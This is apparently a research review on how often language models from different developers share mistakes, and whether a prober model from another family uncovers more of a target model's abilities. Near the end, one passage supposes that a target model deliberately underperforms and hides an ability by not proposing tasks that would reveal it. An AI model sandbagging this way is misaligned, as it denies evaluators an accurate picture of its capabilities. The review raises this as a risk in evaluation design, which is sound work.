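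Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger ones. A judge would therefore mark a target wrong on questions that the target can answer and the judge can't.

### Agreement across developers

More recent studies cover newer models, and some use better baselines. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (67%). GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed (71%), and the same wrong answer as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%). Ding estimated the rates expected by chance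 by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference a model has for particular letters. The chance rates were 31%, 38% and 27%, respectively. The first two results were clearly above chance (p = 0.003 and 0.005), and the third was not (p = 0.07).

These errors were confident, meaning that each model usually gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. But the evidence is weak, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. Each result depends on 15 questions or fewer, and GPT-4.1 is in every pair, so the three results aren't independent confirmations. Shuffling corrects for a model's tendency to pick certain letters, but not for an option that is especially tempting on one question. All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the official answer is B and every model chose D. Ding suspects that a few questions in the set are ambiguous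 or have the wrong official answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, the vote would have been right on more than 98% of the questions, so the models' errors overlapped a great deal.

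Two other findings from the study are less informative than they look. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the models collectively know the answers, as Manrique and colleagues conclude, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. They also report that models cluster by capability and not by developer, but the clusters may only reflect how often the models were right, because they measured closeness by raw agreement. For example, they found Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on about 79% of questions for the first pair and 71% for the second.

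### Predicting shared failure from ordinary writing

If two models err together because of something about the models and not just the test, it might also show in what they write on other subjects. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such a link. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the answers with a program that compresses text. The program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share many patterns take less space compressed together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

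(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Part of this distance depends on which characters each model uses most. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the characters of each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part that the shuffled texts could account for. The remaining distance reflects the order in which the models put the characters.

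They then measured how often pairs of models failed together on ten unrelated benchmarks. To set the baseline for chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, which accounts for wrong options that many models choose. Pairs whose writing differed more failed together less often. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 in the fifth with the least similar.

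So some property of a pair of models carries over from one task to another. The association is modest, however. A correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models that write very differently from one another would make a group more reliable.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Errors in the answer key are one possible explanation. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both know the right one will appear to make the same mistake. This can falsely suggest that more accurate models share more mistakes, because bad questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have the wrong official answer, and the models' real errors are unrelated. Two models that know 60% of the answers will give the same "wrong" answer on about 36% of the questions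 that both appear to miss. For two models that know 90%, the figure is about 73%. A small number of bad questions could therefore explain much of the stronger agreement among accurate models.

There is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, different models' errors on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but excluding those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

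These questions also had no answer options, so tempting wrong answers and a preference for certain answer letters can't explain the correlation. Both may matter more on multiple-choice tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched the answers of 24 models for patterns beyond overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain letters, which came mainly from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

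Some questions are harder than others, or depend on information no model has. Among the Colombian questions that nearly every model missed, some referred to a document the researchers had not supplied, and one concerned a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes of shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had already made the same judgment. All nine models disagreed with the majority of people on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed with each other, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the models' accuracy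 as a panel and that of nine independent voters.

However, different things may be hard for models than for people, so this probably underestimates the role of difficulty. About half of the errors that all nine models made were also incorrect verdicts of "contradiction". The models may have applied a stricter meaning of the word than most of the people did, which would be more a shared convention than a shared inability.

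*Distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's output, is another possible cause and could explain some unusually similar pairs. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers know of no public link between the two models. One may derive from the other, or both from a third. But unless distillation is nearly universal, it should make only certain pairs very similar, whereas every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more than random guessing would predict.

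Shared training data would fit this general pattern better. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so models from different companies could pick up the same false beliefs from it. None of these studies tests this idea directly. That would require training otherwise identical models on different texts and checking whether their errors diverge. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, since nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

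Most current language models share errors much as related models do, and having the same developer seems to add little to the overlap. The effect in Kim and colleagues' regressions is only a few percentage points, Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a difference between models of the same family and others, and Henniger and Poesia found no same-developer advantage in their puzzle duels.

### From shared errors to shared blind spots

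All of these studies give the models questions to answer. To infer shared blind spots from them, we would also have to assume that models which make similar mistakes would choose similar questions to ask. This is plausible if the same gaps in the training data cause both similarities. A model trained on little text about a subject may answer questions on it badly and seldom bring it up. But a model can also lack an ability that its training data covers at length.

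Studies of open-ended writing come closer to testing which ideas models produce. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models give similar answers to prompts with no single right answer. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also compared models with people. In 245 of 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers to the same prompt were more similar in meaning than two people's answers. As with errors, being related added little similarity. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), creative answers from Llama models varied slightly less than those from unrelated models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

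These comparisons need a baseline too, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a length and style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore compares the distance between two models' answers with the distance between answers from a single model. Even a well-measured similarity would be only indirect evidence about probers, because a prober has to choose its own tasks rather than respond to a given one, such as writing a poem about the sea.

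Tieman and Markou's data allow a rough check of the missing premise, that models which make similar mistakes also have similar ideas, since they cover both errors and open-ended answers for the same models. If the premise held, pairs whose open-ended answers had similar meanings should have failed together more often. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was −0.019, indistinguishable from zero. The models' answers were all fairly close in meaning, which makes a link hard to detect, and none of the prompts asked for tests of another model. Still, the result doesn't support inferring shared blind spots from shared errors.

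Writing software tests is closer to what a prober does, because the test writer has to imagine how a program might fail. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests focus on the kinds of mistake that models make and miss many bugs that people introduce, such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. The models that write tests and the models that write code therefore seem to share a blind spot. *Coding Triangle* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that model-written tests differ from the reference tests and catch a wider range of errors. In both studies, the models were told which programming problem to write tests for.

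A direct test of shared blind spots would compare the abilities that different probers miss. Suppose evaluators teach a target 100 unusual abilities, and each of two related probers, over many runs, proposes tasks for 40 of them. If their omissions were independent, both would miss about 36 of the 100 (0.6 × 0.6 × 100). If both miss 55, their omissions overlap far more than chance predicts. Some abilities are harder for anyone to think of, so the evaluators would repeat the comparison with probers from different developers, and with people. If two unrelated probers also found 40 each and both missed 55, the overlap would not be due to the first two being related. If people found many of the 55, the models would share a blind spot, since those abilities were not too obscure to think of.

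Each prober would also need its own archive and judge of novelty. If one model filters both probers' proposals, as GPT-4o did in Automated Capability Discovery, probers with quite different ideas could end up with similar lists.

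## Whether a prober from another model family sees more

Models from different developers share many errors, so a prober from another developer may be less independent than one would hope. It can still be worth adding if it has ideas or abilities that the first prober lacks. That would be less likely if strong models' abilities were nested, with each model able to do everything weaker models can do and more.

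### Strong models pass different tasks

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of professional judgement, suggests that they are not nested. It gave 16 models 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is usually wrong. In one, a manager wants a performance plan for a disruptive senior engineer. The file mentions in passing that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he alone looks after three critical systems. A good plan would avoid goals that depend on his colleagues' cooperation, since he could blame them in court, and would make him document the systems. Every leading model wrote an ordinary coaching plan. The models can explain the relevant ideas when asked, so the benchmark tests whether they notice unprompted that those ideas apply. A prober needs a similar skill to think of an ability that nobody has mentioned.

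Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, and any answer that failed a core criterion scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. Both passed 26 tasks, only Opus passed another 35, and only GPT-5.4 passed another 21, for a combined total of 82. The eight models with the widest coverage passed 113 tasks between them, 44 of which only one of the eight passed.

Chance could produce a split like this even if neither model had an ability that the other lacked. Suppose both models are capable of passing the same 110 tasks, and that on each one Opus has a 55% chance of passing and GPT-5.4 a 43% chance, independently. On average, Opus alone would pass about 34 tasks, GPT-5.4 alone would pass 21, and both would pass 26, which is almost exactly the observed split. Maloo acknowledges that measurement noise could explain the low overlap. Each model did the whole set three times, and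 the published results come from its best run. A model's best and worst total scores typically differed by only one to three percentage points, but a model could get the same total twice by passing different tasks. Comparing two Opus runs would show how much of the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 is chance.

The results by type of task are better evidence that the models differ. Opus passed 50% of the tasks about people whose interests conflict with those of the person they act for, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. GPT-5.4 passed 55% of the strategy tasks, and Opus passed almost none. But each gap depends on only a few tasks.

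The way Maloo built the benchmark is perhaps more relevant to probers than the scores, because drafting marking criteria is much closer to a prober's work than answering questions is. At least three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each drafted criteria for every task, so that one model's blind spots would not carry over into the final version. Maloo then chose among the drafts, and reports that no model reliably caught every trap. One might spot a conflict of interest but forget to require that the answer use the data, while another made a different omission. This is Maloo's impression, not a count, and the models had an expert's explanation of each task.

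### Claude as GPT-4o's prober

In one run of Automated Capability Discovery, Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the target but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the prober. In 5,000 generations, Claude produced 2,873 task families that passed the novelty filter, and these formed 46 clusters. When GPT-4o probed itself, it produced 1,330 families in 25 clusters.

Claude's tasks covered largely the same areas as GPT-4o's, but also included some that were more abstract, on subjects such as quantum-inspired biology and reasoning based on synaesthesia. In one, GPT-4o had to design a language for a species that lives in a dark, watery world and communicates by echolocation, and its design passed. In another, it had to use ten given colour words as the key to a cipher, but it used animal names instead.

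The number of new task families depended much more on the prober than on the target. GPT-4o produced 1,395 when it probed Llama 3 8B, about as many as when it probed itself, and in broadly similar categories. Changing the prober to Claude more than doubled the number. So the stable pattern of tasks that Lu and colleagues call the target's "capability signature" probably depends a good deal on the prober.

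However, more varied tasks don't necessarily reveal more capabilities. The novelty filter compares tasks' names and descriptions as well as their instructions, so an unusual subject can make a task look new. A task about a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation and another about a language for creatures that communicate by smell might both pass the filter, but they would test much the same ability. The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. The clustering program needed at least 16 tasks to form a cluster, so a run with twice as many tasks could produce more clusters without being more varied.

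It is also unclear how many of GPT-4o's successes on Claude's tasks were real. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively. GPT-4o still judged the tasks that code couldn't score, so it was in effect grading its own answers. The human survey covered only the tasks that GPT-4o had set for itself.

The run shows that a prober from another family can have different ideas, and Lu and colleagues reasonably recommend using several probers. It does not show that Claude found an ability that Claude itself lacked, which would have required testing Claude on its own tasks. To find out how much a second family adds, the researchers could compare the combined discoveries of GPT-4o and Claude with those from two GPT-4o runs at the same total cost.

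### Checking answers from another family

A second family might also help with recognising success. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions, which ranged from Sudoku and mathematics to general knowledge. They measured how much a judge helps by its *verifier gain*:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

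For example, if 5% of answers are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, about 17% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

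Self-checking may have added little partly because some models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The averages for self-checking and cross-family checking don't isolate the effect of family, and some of the advantage of judging other families may come from differences in the solvers' strength. When a strong model judges itself, most of the answers are already correct, so there is little to gain. When it judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models. With the same error rates, the judge in the example would gain about 7 points with a solver that is right 90% of the time and 30 points with one that is right half the time. Weaker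 models' mistakes also tend to be easier to spot.

The families are also more closely related than their names suggest. The four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own model, R1, yet the researchers count a DeepSeek model judging a Qwen2.5 model as a cross-family pair. A developer choosing a judge should therefore compare how the models solve problems rather than rely on company names.

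Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried a cheaper check. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it without giving a verdict. The researchers look at the probability that the reader gives to each token of the answer, p₁ to p_T, and calculate

cross-model perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If the reader gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity means that the reader gives the answer's tokens low probabilities, which may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

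Gorbett and Jana scored this signal by its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher value than a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the writer's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on the GSM8K maths problems, at 0.62 against 0.58. On TriviaQA, the writer's own uncertainty did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.75 without supporting passages and 0.73 against 0.66 with them.

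On MMLU, the size of the reader's lead in accuracy over the writer made no detectable difference (correlation 0.12, p = 0.71). On TriviaQA, a larger lead helped (0.63, p = 0.03). Gorbett and Jana suggest that on tests like MMLU, using a reader from another family can substitute for using a stronger one. But their detailed results give reason to doubt that family explains the success. For two small writers, they tried both a larger reader from the same family and a reader of similar size from another family. The AUROCs were as follows.

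| Writer and test | Reader from the same family | Reader from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, MMLU | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 0.5B, TriviaQA with passages | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B, TriviaQA without passages | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 1B, TriviaQA without passages | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The reader from the same family did at least as well every time. Strength can't fully explain this, because on MMLU the reader from Llama 1B's own family gave the better signal despite being less accurate than the Qwen reader (62% against 72%). One possible reason is that related models phrase things alike. Gorbett and Jana note that their measure can penalise a correct answer for its wording, and that wording would be less surprising to a related reader. Two small writers are too few to be conclusive, but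 the table doesn't support choosing a reader just because it comes from another family.

Every reader was at least as accurate as the writer, so the study does not test a weaker prober reading a stronger target's answers. Results for the pairs closest in accuracy were discouraging. On TriviaQA with passages, Mistral 7B was right 64% of the time and Qwen 7B 65%. When Qwen read Mistral's answers, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

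Disagreement between the prober and the target is a poor sign that the target is wrong when the target is much more accurate. Suppose the target is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the prober on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the target will be right on six out of seven of those. A developer who threw out every disputed answer would mostly be throwing out correct ones, including any that showed an ability the prober lacks. Disagreement would still carry a little information, because the prober disputes 60% of the target's wrong answers and only 40% of its right ones. A prober that could only guess would dispute half of each, so its disagreement would carry no information, whatever family it came from.

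### How much a second prober adds

The value of a second prober depends on how often it misses the same abilities as the first. If each misses a share m of the target's abilities, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m).

Suppose two probers each miss 30% of a model's abilities. If their misses are independent, the correlation between them, r, is 0, and both probers miss the same 9% of abilities. If r is 0.5, the share they both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. So if the first prober misses 30 abilities out of 100, the second will find 21 of them if r is 0 but only 10 or 11 if r is 0.5.

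A weak second prober can be a better addition than a strong one if its misses overlap less with the first prober's. If the first prober misses 30 of 100 abilities, a second that misses 50 independently of the first leaves 15 undiscovered. A second that misses only 30 leaves 19.5 if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. Mahran's criterion is similar, since it holds that a new examiner helps only if it makes a distinction that the others don't.

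Nobody has measured r for the abilities that probers overlook, and measured correlations between wrong answers are not a substitute. Even if we knew r for two probers, we could not calculate from it how much a third would add. Suppose no model would think of 15 of the 100 abilities, and each prober independently misses another 15 of the remaining 85. Two probers will both miss about 17.6 abilities, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41. Adding a third reduces the number missed by all of them to about 15.5, and adding more cannot reduce it below 15.

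Adding a second prober also adds mistakes. If a model has 100 abilities, and each prober reports 70 of them along with 20 false ones, the two together find 91 real abilities, provided their successes are independent. But if none of their false reports coincide, they also report 40 false abilities, and the share of reports that are true falls from 78% to 69%. Accepting only the abilities that both report would remove those errors but leave just 49 real ones. It would be better for each prober to test the other's reports with fresh tasks, graded by code or against known answers where possible.

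### More compute, the target itself, or people

Instead of adding another family, a developer could give the same prober more time and better tools. In the puzzle duels, GPT-5.5 gave wrong sample solutions far less often when it reasoned more, so more reasoning can help a prober write valid tasks. It is less clear that more reasoning helps a prober think of them. On KWBench, GPT-5.4 passed 47 tasks, but a version set to reason much longer (xHigh) passed only 28. The models could run code on every task, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain why they so often missed the point. One comparison between two settings is weak evidence, but extra runs also did little for GPT-4o, which returned to the same areas when Lu and colleagues restarted its exploration of itself.

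A developer can also use the target as its own prober. This can't reveal abilities the prober lacks, since the two are the same model, but the developer mostly wants to know what the target can do, whether or not the prober can do it too. A strong target may also think of tasks that no weaker model would. It is less useful as a judge of its own answers, as the small gains from self-checking suggest, but the developer can reduce this problem by having a program or a model from another family grade them. A target that deliberately underperforms may also avoid proposing tasks that would expose the ability it is hiding, so the target shouldn't be the only source of tasks.

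Human specialists can supply ideas that don't come from any model. Of KWBench's 223 tasks, 185 came from real professional incidents, and practitioners checked that the situations were realistic. On 107 of the tasks, all 16 models failed. People can evidently still think of tests that show what models miss, although that is easier than thinking of tests for abilities that people don't have. Specialists can also recognise good work in their own field, where a model might be misled by confident prose.

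GPT-4o's exploration of itself cost about ten cents per generation, and no human specialist could write and mark tasks at that price. Specialists are therefore most useful for checking a short list of surprising results. If no person has the ability being tested, they would need records or an experiment to determine whether the target had succeeded.

### What another family cannot supply

If all model families have learned from much the same text, they may all miss the same things. Every model scored zero on 19 of the KWBench tasks because it took a cooperative or helpful view of a situation in which somebody was acting strategically. In one task, a company pays for bug reports and the number of bugs found rises by 316%. Every model praised the result without pointing out that 67% of the bugs were found by the developer who had written the code. Maloo suggests this is because professional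 writing is mostly cooperative and training rewards agreeable answers, but did not test either explanation. Asking more of these models to review the bug scheme would have produced the same praise.

If a developer's model is ahead of every rival, any prober from another family will be weaker than the target. The prober can still contribute ideas and set tasks with planted solutions, but its judgments of difficult answers are likely to be less reliable. A rival that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some areas. On KWBench, the eight lowest-ranked models passed three tasks that the eight with the widest coverage all failed, though with so many models this could be luck.

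A developer that wants to use a competitor's model as the prober also needs the competitor to make it available, and the competitor may refuse. If the prober runs on the competitor's computers and revises its tasks based on the target's results, the developer has to send the competitor examples of what an unreleased model can do. The prober may also decline to write tasks about hacking or weapons, which are among the abilities that a developer most needs to know about.

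An open model avoids much of this because the developer can run it privately. It also gives the developer the token probabilities that Gorbett and Jana's method requires, which a commercial service may not provide. But the best open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so a developer who chooses an open model for privacy usually gets a less capable prober. An outside institute could instead run a rival's model against the target without showing the rival the results, if both companies gave it access.
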